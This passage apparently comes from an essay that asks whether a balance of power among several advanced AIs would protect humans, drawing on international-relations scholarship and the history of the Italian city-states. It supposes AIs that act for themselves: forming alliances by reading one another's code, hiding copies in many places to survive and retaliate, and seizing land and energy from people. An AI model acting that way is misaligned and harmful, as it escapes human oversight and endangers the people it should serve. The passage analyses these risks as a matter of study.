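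AIs may have some advantages over states. They might read one another's programs and so form more reliable alliances, and they could respond to a threat as fast as it grew. Copies hidden in many places might survive an attack, as nuclear submarines do, but they would deter an attacker only if they could also retaliate. A lasting balance seems most likely if several AIs are similar in ability and attacks are slow or easy to survive, which is close to Hopf's conclusion about Europe.

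### Would a balance protect humans?

A balance of power protects great powers from one another. Deutsch and Singer required only that *most* members survive, and they cited the historian Arnold Toynbee's account of Italy, where the number of city-states fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. Most disappeared even though several powers remained. The nuclear balance of the Cold War also did not prevent wars in Korea and Vietnam, where the superpowers fought lesser opponents or backed opposing sides.

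How much humans would gain from a balance among AIs depends on who controls the AIs. If governments or companies control them, each has people it wants to defend, and its AI is one of its weapons. A balance would then protect humans about as well as it does now, with the same risk of war. If the AIs act for themselves, humans are more like the small Italian cities. Humans might survive if they had something one of the AIs needed, or if a strong enough AI cared about them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument for several superintelligences relies on the second possibility.

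Humans might also be safe, but only as long as the AIs were too busy competing with each other to attack them. The rivalry could equally give the AIs a reason to seize the land and energy that people use.

Waltz compared the balance of power with the checks and balances that the founders of the United States wanted in their government. Those checks benefit citizens because citizens can use votes and courts to turn one branch against another. A small state in a balance of power has no such right and depends on some great power finding it worth defending. Several AIs would protect humans the way branches of government protect citizens only if humans had a dependable way to make at least one AI act on their behalf.
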